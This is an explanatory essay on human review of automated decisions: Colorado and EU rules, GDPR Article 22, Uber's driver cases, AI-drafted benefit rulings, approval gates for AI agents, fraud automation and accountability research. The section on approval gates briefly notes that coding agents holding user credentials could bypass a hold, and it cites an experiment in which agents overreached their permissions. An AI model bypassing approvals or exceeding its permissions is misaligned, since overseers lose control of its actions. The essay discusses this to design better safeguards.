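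*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, reports that Colorado's new rules give an employer 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish the review. If the employer used the full time for both the disclosure and the review, a rejected job applicant could wait 75 days even if she requested the review immediately. By then someone else would probably have the job. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a draft from October 2026 would have required companies to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. Such a pause would help someone about to lose a benefit more than it would help a rejected job applicant.

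Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. Staney adds that the rules bar AI from assisting in the review. But companies owe a review only where it is commercially reasonable, which depends on factors such as the cost, the harm to the person and the availability of qualified staff. Some companies that refuse on this ground may justify the refusal more fully than they justified the original rejection because, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports, they must support the refusal with specific evidence.

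The rejection does come with reasons, but they can be thin. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required a specific statement of the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. Under the draft, "internal standards or policies" was too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" was specific enough. The second phrase explains the outcome to an applicant with a short employment history but doesn't justify it.

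### Colorado's presumption of influence

These duties apply only if a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the Act's definition, quoted in National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the tool's output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one. That threshold is much lower than California's "primarily relies". The definition was vague enough that the Colorado Department of Law asked the public for help with it in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

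The attorney general adopted the final wording on 19 November 2026. Staney quotes Rule 6.2, which presumes that a tool's output influenced a hiring decision if the output was something like a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. A recruiter who glances at a score before deciding therefore triggers the presumption.

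The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including evidence that she independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and that she had the time reasonably necessary to do so, the authority and the expertise. It also helps if her decision went against the output. Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their scores. The presumption applies to her, and the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review, but not if she simply hires the person at the top of the list.

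If an employer rebuts the presumption, the Act does not cover the decision, and the employer no longer owes the applicant a disclosure or a second review. A company that rejects thousands of people a year therefore has a strong incentive to keep records of how its recruiters decide. Applicants get a more careful first decision, though they lose the right to learn much about it.

At the rulemaking hearing in October, speakers disagreed about what to presume when the tool and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Some wanted the test to depend on whether the employer relied on the tool, while others supported a presumption for certain outputs, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

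The presumption seems the better choice because a manager who examined every file can produce the same shortlist as one who copied the ranking, and only the employer has the evidence to tell them apart.

One of the August proposals would have let an employer produce that evidence and rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Nobody can defer to a score they haven't seen, and a dated note would have proved that the judgment came first. The evidence that Staney lists from the adopted rule is easier to assemble afterwards, from calendars and interview notes, but it reveals less about what the manager thought before the score appeared.

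According to Staney, a federal court order restricts enforcement of the Act until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days' notice to fix a violation if it can still be fixed.

### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance against a database, such as faces in camera footage against photographs of suspects. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Like the rules on recruitment software, it will apply from December 2027.

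The word "separately" is important. Suppose each verifier misses 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches will get past both. If the second verifier sees the first one's approval and follows it, the pair will miss 20%, the same as one person working alone. In practice the figure will probably be in between, because a blurred photograph that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

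Neither verifier has to write reasons. Recital 73 of the Act suggests that it can be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether either of them noticed that the suspect has a scar and the person in the footage doesn't.

Under a wide exception, the EU or a member state can set aside the two-person rule by law in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, and mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

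Article 5 of the Act does require written reasons in advance for one use of AI. Where national law lets police use live facial recognition in public places, they must send a reasoned request to a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an urgent case they may start first but must submit the request within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. The procedure is similar to applying for a search warrant. The request has to justify using the cameras, but not the later decision to stop a person the software has matched.

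### Solely automated decisions in EU and UK law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a wider range of decisions, restricting those that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

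A company can avoid the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR by putting a person in the process, so EU regulators have tried to define what that person must do. Under their 2018 guidance, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is. That record describes the process in general, and Article 22 does not require the reviewer to write down reasons for each case.

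In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the restriction harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a score that a bank relied on when it refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. As with California's "primarily relies" test, the restriction can apply even when a human makes the final decision, so someone has to establish how much the bank's staff depended on the score.

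The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with a test of "meaningful human involvement". A decision made without such involvement counts as solely automated, and whoever applies the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than under the GDPR. British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, although tight limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. But they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. If an employer's reviewers rubber-stamp dismissals, its only breach may therefore be a failure to offer these safeguards. That gives it less reason than an employer in Amsterdam to keep proof that its reviewers examined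 the cases.

### Uber's reviewers under these tests

The Uber litigation shows how much the burden of proof matters. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its manual reviews and ruled against the drivers on the closed accounts. Two years later, the Court of Appeal considered much the same arrangement but required evidence of what the two reviewers had contributed. Uber did not have enough evidence to satisfy the court for three of the four drivers.

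Judged against Colorado's list of evidence, Uber had written protocols but nothing to show that its reviewers had independently analysed these three cases. Its interview with the fourth driver comes closer to such an analysis because it gave Uber information the software did not have.

California's standard would have been easier to meet, if it covered drivers at all. A reviewer could have written "checked the trip records, pattern confirmed," relying on the same data that triggered the flag, and this would arguably have corroborated the output. It might not have persuaded the Dutch judges, who thought it important that Uber had not heard the drivers' side.

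If the Dutch regulator is right, there was no reviewer to write notes in the separate case that led to the August 2026 fine, so better notes would not have helped.

### Reasons drafted by generative AI

A reviewer who must write reasons can now have software write them, which raises the question of whether those reasons count as the reviewer's own. One test case is Nevada, where the state's employment department arranged in 2024 for Google to build a system for unemployment benefit appeals. After a referee hears an appeal, the system reads the transcript and evidence and drafts a ruling, which the referee reviews before issuing it. Officials said that no ruling would go out without human review and that drafting would take minutes instead of hours.

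Courts have long allowed decision-makers to sign words that someone else wrote, as when law clerks draft opinions for judges. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winning side's proposed findings, but it held that the findings are still the court's own. Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Cojocaru* (2013), a case about a brain injury at birth in which the trial judge had copied 321 of 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions. It held that the copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. Copying would do so only if a reasonable person would conclude from it that the judge had not considered the issues independently.

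On this view, Nevada's referee is in a strong position because she presided over the hearing, watched the witnesses and may have decided the case before the software produced any text. Uber's reviewers, by contrast, received a flag about a driver they had never met.

The objection is that a generated draft differs from copied submissions. In *Cojocaru*, a lawyer had written the text, the other side had answered it, and the judge had heard both. But nobody argues against the software's draft before the referee reads it. Pasquale and Malgieri's objection to machine-written grounds also applies, since the draft may contain a reason that no person held until the referee signed it.

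A draft also proposes an outcome. Suppose an employer dismissed a cashier after she threatened to quit, and she testified, "I told him I'd quit if he changed my shifts". The software might write that she had resigned, and she could lose the benefits as a result. A referee who has already concluded that the employer fired her will probably spot the mistake, but one who is still undecided and has twenty more appeals waiting may find the draft convincing. If the referee had to write the ruling herself, she would have to look for testimony that the cashier resigned, and she would find none.

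A referee who checks the draft against the whole transcript loses much of the time the draft saved. An hour of testimony runs to roughly 9,000 words, which takes about 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. She may remember the hearing well enough to check only the disputed points, but this is less likely if the draft reaches her weeks later.

Mistakes of fact are also difficult to undo. The cashier can appeal to the state's Board of Review, but after that, Nevada's courts generally have to accept the board's factual findings if evidence supports them. Her remark about quitting might look like such evidence.

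The test should be whether the referee reached the decision and its main grounds before she saw the software's draft. Requiring her to type every sentence would be too strict. She could record the decision and grounds in a few lines, such as "fired, did not resign; manager unsure of the date". The software could then turn her note into a ruling, and an auditor could compare the two. Without such a note, an auditor who finds that the referee changed nothing in the draft can't tell whether she carefully agreed with it or didn't review it at all.

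None of the laws described here requires such a note. Colorado's ban on AI assistance applies only to the review that follows an adverse outcome, so employers may still let software draft the reasons for the original rejection.

### Who must write, and when

| Rule | Who must write what | When | Does a missing text block the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | The employer writes a notice that a person corroborated the output; the reviewer need not write reasons | When it informs the employee | No, but the employer may not use an output it can't corroborate |
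| Colorado, SB26-189 | The deployer describes the tool's role in the decision | Within 30 days after an adverse outcome | No |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Nobody has to write reasons; logs can record the two verifications | Before anyone acts on a match | No, but a missing verification does, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 5, live facial recognition by police | The police write a reasoned request | Before each use, or within 24 hours in urgent cases | Yes, except at the start of an urgent use |
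| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody has to write the reviewer's reasons | No set time | No, but a court may treat the decision as automated if there is no evidence of real review |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The organisation informs the person about a significant automated decision; a reviewer need not write reasons | No set time for a reviewer's reasons | No |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | The referee issues a written ruling, which software may draft | When the referee decides the appeal | Yes, but the software's draft can supply the text |

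## How software holds a decision until reasons are recorded

Software can stop a decision from taking effect when the reviewer's reasons are missing, which few laws do. Programmers call the mechanism an approval gate. Most of the recent designs come from engineers working on AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. These designs would also work in a benefits office.

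Suppose a city in the EU pays a tenant a housing benefit of €640 a month. Software compares claims with payroll records and finds that an employer reported €1,900 in September wages she did not declare. The software proposes suspending her benefit from 1 December.

The gate saves a proposed action and pauses it. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores every detail of the action and later resumes from exactly that point, so the action that runs is the one the reviewer saw. The agent can do other work while the action is paused.

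A rule then assigns the proposal to a risk tier. Correcting a misspelt street name can take effect immediately, while a suspension has to wait for a person to review it. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, follows a similar rule that lets the software queue people for human review but not reject anyone on its own.

Next, the gate assembles the evidence. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) suggests giving the approver a package that nobody can alter afterwards, containing the proposed action, its likely side effects, the risks and the alternatives. In the tenant's case, the package might contain the payroll entry, her last declaration, her rent account and the option of writing to her first.

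A named caseworker now approves, edits or rejects the proposal and writes down her reasons. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers these three options. Without the option to edit, a caseworker who agrees with the suspension but thinks it starts too soon would have to accept the date or reject the whole proposal.

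Finally, the gate checks that the record is complete, that the caseworker has the right role and that the pending action matches the one she approved. It sends the suspension to the payment system only if all three checks pass.

The hold doesn't work if the software can reach the payment system another way. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes giving the password to a separate program that acts only after checking the approval. The paper points out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the hold.

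### Which decisions need written reasons

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for security teams at financial firms. In Tier 1, software acts alone, for example when it looks up a suspicious address. In Tier 2, which includes drafting a notification to a regulator, an analyst must countersign. In Tier 3, which covers actions that are severe, hard to reverse or likely to affect customers, a named person must approve the action and record a justification.

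In a worked example, an email that seems to impersonate a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The software rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and it recommends holding the payment, a step the firm can undo. The case goes to Tier 2, so the analyst signs without having to give reasons.

Suspending the tenant's payments looks like a Tier 3 case, but an official could call it reversible because the office can restart the payments and send her the arrears. If she has lost her flat by then, paying the arrears won't get it back. The tier rule should therefore specify whose losses count in deciding whether an action is reversible.

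In this design, an AI agent assigns the tier, based partly on software-generated severity and confidence ratings. If the software underrates the severity, the case may drop to a lower tier, where nobody has to write reasons. A fixed rule that every suspension belongs in Tier 3 would prevent this.

Putting every action in the top tier would create too many approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who get too many start clicking "approve" by reflex. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Coarse categories delay harmless actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

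Fatouros and colleagues specified tests for their design but had not run them. One test would compare the software's choice of tier with the correct tier in prepared scenarios. None of the tests would measure whether analysts who must write a justification catch more wrong proposals, so the design gives no evidence yet that the Tier 3 requirement improves decisions.

### Absent approvers

The person who must approve a request, such as a caseworker, may be on leave when it arrives. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a request that times out either ends or stays on hold, depending on the organisation's settings. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) is stricter. It recommends refusing an action when nobody approves it in time, and forbids software from running a deferred action merely because the deadline has passed. Sharma and Shah also want a plan for absent approvers,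 such as naming a substitute.

If the office refuses suspensions that time out, the tenant keeps her benefit. At worst, until someone reviews the case, the city pays her €640 a month that she is not entitled to.

Automatically refusing a request that nobody answers in time is a safe default only if refusal leaves the person's situation unchanged. If a benefits office required approval for renewals, an unanswered renewal request would expire and cut off the recipient's benefits, although nobody had decided that she should lose the money.

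### Changes after approval

Suppose the caseworker approves the suspension on Monday. On Tuesday the software recalculates and moves the start date forward to 1 November. An ordinary log would still show that she approved a suspension.

Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved proposal, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. Before the action runs, a program checks four things:

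- The case went through the kind of approval that the rules require for it.
- The reviewer decided under the version of the policy, and the state of the approval records, that the system fixed at the start.
- The action is identical to the one she approved. If she edited the proposal, the record has separate fingerprints for the original, her change and the result.
- Any reuse of an earlier approval, or any automatic approval, met the conditions set for it.

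If a check fails, the program blocks the action. The new start date would fail the third check.

A change in the facts is harder to detect. Suppose on Tuesday the tenant uploads a letter in which the employer says the wages belong to a colleague with the same surname. The proposal has not changed, so its fingerprint still matches. In *Faramesh* (2026), the system evaluates an approved action again under the current policy and circumstances before releasing it. This could stop the suspension, but only if the office has set the system to reopen the case when the tenant submits a new letter.

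Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the first check on 999 artificial workflows, some with a missing or wrong approval step, and it classified all of them correctly. They also replayed 271,035 records of past decisions about computer code, translations and writing suggestions. Wherever a record included the approved text, the system reproduced the text's fingerprint.

The replay also tested whether an organisation could save work by reusing an earlier approval when a new case exactly matches an old one on chosen fields. This would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews and 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but in about 38% of the skipped writing reviews, the writer had decided differently. For translations, the researchers added a rule that let supposedly low-risk drafts through without review. In roughly 63% of the extra cases it let through, the recorded human decision was different.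 The records made it possible to trace these disagreements to the rule.

These results suggest that reusing the reasons for one benefit suspension in another is risky. Two tenants' records can match on employer, month and wage even when one tenant earned the wages and the other did not.

The study involved no reviewers and compared the system's decisions with people's past decisions rather than with correct answers. According to the paper, a valid approval record does not show that the reviewer decided correctly.

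### A record for one suspension

*ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, lists what a record of human authorisation should contain, including the evidence the approver viewed and the exact version they authorised. The invented record below combines *ANASSA*'s fields with those from Sharma and Shah and from Bindschaedler and colleagues, and adds fields for reasons.

| Field | Entry | What it shows about the review |
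|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Suspend housing benefit of €640 a month from 1 December | Nothing; the software wrote it |
| Machine-written rationale | Undeclared wages of €1,900 in September | Nothing; the software wrote it |
| Risk tier | 3, suspension of a payment | Only that the office required reasons |
| Policy version | Benefit rules, October 2026 | Only which rules applied |
| Reviewer | J. Visser, senior caseworker | Who is accountable |
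| Evidence supplied | Payroll entry, September declaration, rent account | What she could have read |
| Evidence opened | Payroll entry at 10:04, declaration at 10:06 | That she opened two of the three files, but not that she read them |
| Evidence added | Called the employer at 10:15; obtained a payslip with the tenant's date of birth | Engagement, if the call and payslip are genuine |
| Decision | Approved with a change: start on 15 December | Possibly engagement, depending on the reason for the change |
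| Reasons | "Payslip confirms the wages are hers. She has until 10 December to reply, so payment should not stop before then." | Engagement, because the reasons use facts that are not in the machine-written rationale |
| Evidence against | "She says the job ended on 12 September. The payslip covers work until the 30th." | Engagement, because she tested the tenant's account |
| Time of approval | 17 November, 10:31 | That approval came before the suspension |
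| Fingerprint of the approved version | 7c1e 90b4 | That the office can detect later changes |

The call to the employer is the best evidence that Visser engaged with the case, because an auditor can verify it. The written reasons are weaker evidence on their own. Visser could have filled in the form by typing "undeclared wages confirmed", which only repeats the software's rationale. A language model could write a more detailed paragraph from the same file, but it could not truthfully report a call that nobody made.

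Visser may have changed the start date because she noticed the tenant's deadline, or she may move every suspension by two weeks. An auditor would have to compare this record with her others to tell which.

A careful reviewer can also leave a poor record. If the payroll entry had already contained the tenant's date of birth, Visser might have had no reason to call anyone. Her record would then have looked much like that of a colleague who opened the same two files and approved the decision without reading them.

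Many of the designs don't clearly collect reasons. Neither *ANASSA* nor Sharma and Shah list reasons among the contents of a human decision record. *Agent-First Tool API* describes returning the approver's reasons when she rejects an action, but describes no equivalent for approvals. Reviewers would then have the same incentive to agree as the staff who used SweetREX. Fatouros and colleagues' Tier 3 is the exception, since it requires a justification for approval.

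### Automation that depends on fresh audits

A bank can't ask an analyst to write reasons for every card payment. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes deciding for whole groups of payments whether software may act alone. A model gives each payment a fraud score. Software may approve low-scoring payments or block high-scoring ones by itself only while recent audits show that it makes few enough mistakes. Analysts handle the rest.

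To collect the evidence, the bank audits a random sample of payments and waits until it knows which were fraudulent. For each range of scores, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate, so that a lucky sample does not make the software look too good. It also adds an allowance for how much the risk may have changed since the audits. Software may act alone on that range if

upper bound on error rate + (assumed change per day × average age of audits in days) ≤ error limit.

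In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audits with an average age of about 15 days found 85 errors, or 1.28%. Deng assumed that the risk did not change over time, so the upper bound of 1.91% was within the 2% limit and the software could approve these payments. If the bank had assumed that the risk might rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper bound would have been about 2.06%. Payments in that range of scores would have gone back to the analysts, though a narrower range might still have qualified for automatic approval.

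The software approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments in that period and left 490 to analysts. Analysts also had to audit 308 of the automatic approvals, so they reviewed 798 payments in all. More audits make automation easier to justify but use up the time it was supposed to save.

Deng tested the method on historical data. With no allowance for a change in risk, software could handle 84% of online payments, 67% of card payments and 81% of bitcoin transactions. Deng then assumed that the risk could rise by 2.5% of the error limit in each period, which was a day for online payments and an hour for card payments. Automation fell to about 5% for both kinds of payment and 60% for bitcoin. The fraud scores can't show which assumption is right, so a manager has to choose one and justify it.

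The evidence supported automatic blocking only in the bitcoin data. For online and card payments, software could approve transactions by itself but never block them. Suspending a benefit is more like blocking a payment than approving one, so high automation rates for fraud checks don't support suspending benefits automatically.

Deng simulated the audits and delays, using data that contained no decisions by analysts. Every simulated audit revealed the label in the dataset, but real auditors might defer to the software and miss its mistakes. The error rate would then look low, which would allow even more automation. Anyone who uses this method therefore needs to know that the auditors really check the software's decisions.

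### Auditing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people review an algorithm's rules before it makes decisions. Its example is kidney donation in the United States, where organisations offer each kidney from a deceased donor to patients in a set order. A kidney deteriorates while one patient after another turns it down, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. An organisation can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of order to save it, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

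The researchers trained models on 100,674 kidneys to predict whether a patient would accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. They turned two of the models into rules that a doctor can read. The system uses these rules to recommend keeping to the order of offers or departing from it, and sends the kidney to individual review if the result is too uncertain or the rules contradict each other. In a test on 21,574 other kidneys, the system made a recommendation for 93.5% of them and left 1,393 for individual review. Clinicians could audit the 113 rules behind those recommendations instead of reviewing every kidney.

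One rule recommends departing from the order for certain kidneys that have a good overall quality score but come from donors with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well after transplantation, but someone handling one might assume out of custom that patients will refuse it. Writing the rule down makes this custom visible, so a clinician can question it.

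A language model, not a clinician, audited the rules in the study, using literature it selected and criteria it developed. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. The researchers also used another model in place of human review for the 1,393 unsettled kidneys. They say the human side needs more work, including studies of how clinicians interpret, trust or override the rules.

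The predictions were right for about 80% of the test kidneys. The system would have offered about 17% of the easily placed kidneys out of order, needlessly passing over patients. A clinician who approves a rule has to decide whether its mistakes are acceptable without knowing which patients they will affect.

### Approving the case or the rule

Approving rules instead of reviewing every kidney can save a lot of time. If a clinician needed ten minutes per kidney, reviewing all 21,574 would take about 3,600 hours. Spending two hours on each of the 113 rules would take 226 hours. Someone would still have to review the 1,393 unsettled kidneys and another 2,710 covered by rules that the language model flagged, which would add about 680 hours. The total would be about 900 hours, roughly a quarter of the original work.

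But a mistake about a rule does more damage, because the 113 rules in the test each applied to at least 180 kidneys on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that having people review only a system's overall performance scales well but detects harm to individuals late.

In the benefits office, the rule might be to suspend payments when payroll records show more than €1,000 in undeclared wages. Like the recruitment software, this rule could have an acceptable error rate and still wrongly suspend payments to one person, the tenant whose recorded wages belong to a colleague. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the decision process itself, so approving only the rule could also make her suspension a solely automated decision.

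*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing people who wrote standing rules for an AI agent with people who approved its actions one at a time. The standing rules blocked less overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under those rules, 15 ran automatically. For the other 133, the agent asked for permission, as the rules required, and the user approved. The participants were setting permissions for software, not judging someone's benefits, so this is weak evidence about caseworkers, but it suggests that requiring software to ask a person offers little protection if the person tends to approve.

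For benefits, the best arrangement is probably for experts to examine the suspension rule before anyone uses it, for software to continue payments automatically, and for a caseworker to give reasons for each suspension. The office can then use those reasons to improve the rule. If caseworkers keep rejecting suspensions because of mix-ups in the payroll data between people with the same surname, the office should make the software compare dates of birth as well.

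## How a justification step could improve detection, and how it could fail

If the benefits office adopts that arrangement, its caseworkers will write reasons before every suspension, but they will still see the same payroll entries and proposals. Writing can help them catch a mistaken suspension only if it changes how they think about the file or makes them look for evidence they would otherwise skip.

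Psychologists study this effect in research on accountability. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by who answers to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed earlier research and asked when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

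Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps, he said, when people expect, before they decide, to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also need to feel free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

### Who will read the reasons, and when

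The theory assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. A caseworker who knows that her supervisor favours suspensions can satisfy him by approving them. If she doesn't know what the reader thinks, she has to imagine what a sensible person might object to. That person might ask how she knows the wages belong to this tenant, so she checks the date of birth on the payslip. But once she has committed to the suspension, admitting doubt is embarrassing, so she will put her effort into showing she was right.

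In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these predictions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on capital punishment and three other political issues. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and the researchers described this person as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating a position, and coders scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Thoughts that covered only one side of an issue scored 1, and thoughts that included two competing considerations scored 3.

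| Audience | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to face someone whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways if they wrote before taking a position, and in simpler ways if they wrote afterwards. Those who knew the audience's views and wrote first tended to shift their opinions towards those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, their opinions averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 among people who answered anonymously.

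Everyone who had to justify an opinion knew this before stating it, so advance warning alone did not produce careful thought. The order of the steps mattered too. A caseworker who clicks "approve" and only then sees a text box is in the same position as the participants who wrote their justification after stating their opinion. The text box should come first, with the buttons inactive until she has filled it in. She should also know about the requirement before she opens the file. Tetlock's *Accountability* describes a study using a murder trial in which accountability helped only when people knew of it before they saw the evidence.

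The 1989 experiment is indirect evidence about how justification would work in a benefits office, because its questions had no right answers and complex thinking can still be wrong. Even the best group averaged only 2.05, below the level of weighing two considerations against each other. Some evidence comes from professionals. In an experiment by Accountable Governance, a research project in Utrecht, regulators recalled information more accurately when they felt accountable.

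### Judging the procedure or the result

A supervisor can judge how a caseworker reached her decision (process accountability) or whether it turned out to be right (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. It draws people's attention to how to decide well, and they may feel less stress if a defensible procedure protects them from blame for bad luck. But in one experiment the paper cites, this advantage held only for analytical tasks, and outcome accountability worked better for tasks that needed an overall impression. Comparing dates of birth on two documents is an analytical task, but deciding whether a tenant is telling the truth may depend more on an overall impression.

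Patil and colleagues also identify a weakness in these studies. Participants usually didn't know what the evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees normally know what their evaluators expect, and may conform to the standard procedure even when it is poor. After a few months, caseworkers will have learned which phrases get through an audit. *Do the Right Thing* found something similar in a simulated meeting of staff from several advertising agencies, where accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what their own constituencies would accept instead of the most accurate information.

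Caseworkers need the office's rules to treat tenants consistently, so the office can't solve this by keeping them secret. It could publish the rules but not tell staff which cases it will audit or what the auditor thinks of those cases.

For the justification step to work, staff must also accept that the auditor has a right to ask for their reasons. Beck quotes the review's warning that people may assert their views more forcefully or disengage from the task if they feel an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them. A caseworker who thinks the form exists to catch her making mistakes will probably write as little as she can.

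### Writing for protection

Even when the requirement is accepted, the written justifications can be useless. A caseworker can copy the software's rationale or, if she has already made up her mind, write a fluent defence without reopening the file. Having to write something can also distort the decision. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people more easily distracted by weak evidence and more receptive to plausible but wrong reasoning. A caseworker looking for a second reason might mention that the tenant was slow to answer a letter, then start to treat this as a sign of fraud.

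She may also feel safer following the software. If she stops a suspension and the tenant turns out to have hidden wages, the file contains a correct recommendation and her signed reasons for rejecting it. If she approves a wrong suspension, she can say she followed the software's recommendation. Legal scholars have made the same argument about judges who use risk scores, and bail decisions in Kentucky are consistent with it. One school therapist told a journalist that he would be unlikely to contradict software that flagged a student as suicidal, because he might be liable.

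A rule that requires reasons only for overrides, like the one for SweetREX, makes agreeing even more attractive.

Two sets of survey experiments suggest that the American public does not assign blame in this way. In the first, roughly 2,800 people read about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver then killed a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions, and in others followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much the judge was to blame.

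Following the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed him more than a judge who decided alone, by 9% of the scale when he followed the algorithm's advice to release the driver and by about 6% when he rejected its advice to jail the driver. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but did not blame the judge any less as a result.

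In a second study of 1,423 people in 2022, these effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant. But when the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. There was also some evidence that people blamed a judge for following the algorithm because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment.

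These results weaken the claim that agreement is a safe choice, but they don't refute it for a benefits office. A caseworker answers to her supervisor, and perhaps to a lawyer, more than to the public. Her behaviour also depends on the blame she expects, which may differ from the blame she would receive. The surveys covered only harmful releases, which everyone can see. If a tenant wrongly loses her benefit and does not appeal, the caseworker's mistake may go unnoticed.

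### A thousand proposed suspensions

An invented example shows how these pressures might change the number of errors. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 suspensions, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. The office could ask for written reasons with every decision, only with overrides, or never.

| Rule | Hit rate | False override rate | Wrong suspensions approved | Correct suspensions overridden | Total errors |
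|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Reasons for every decision | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Reasons only for overrides | 30% | 1% | 35 | 9.5 on average | 44.5 on average |

Without review there would be 50 errors. Ordinary reviewers catch 20 wrong suspensions but override 19 correct ones, so they reduce the total by one.

Requiring reasons only for overrides lowers the total to 44.5, but caseworkers now catch 15 wrong suspensions instead of 20, so five more tenants wrongly lose their benefit. The total falls because caseworkers object less often and most suspensions are correct.

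### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to object

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to say so. Here, the caseworker is trying to notice mistakes in the software's proposals. Each file makes her more or less suspicious, and she overrides the proposal when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong suspensions look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but not always, so she will make some errors wherever she sets her threshold.

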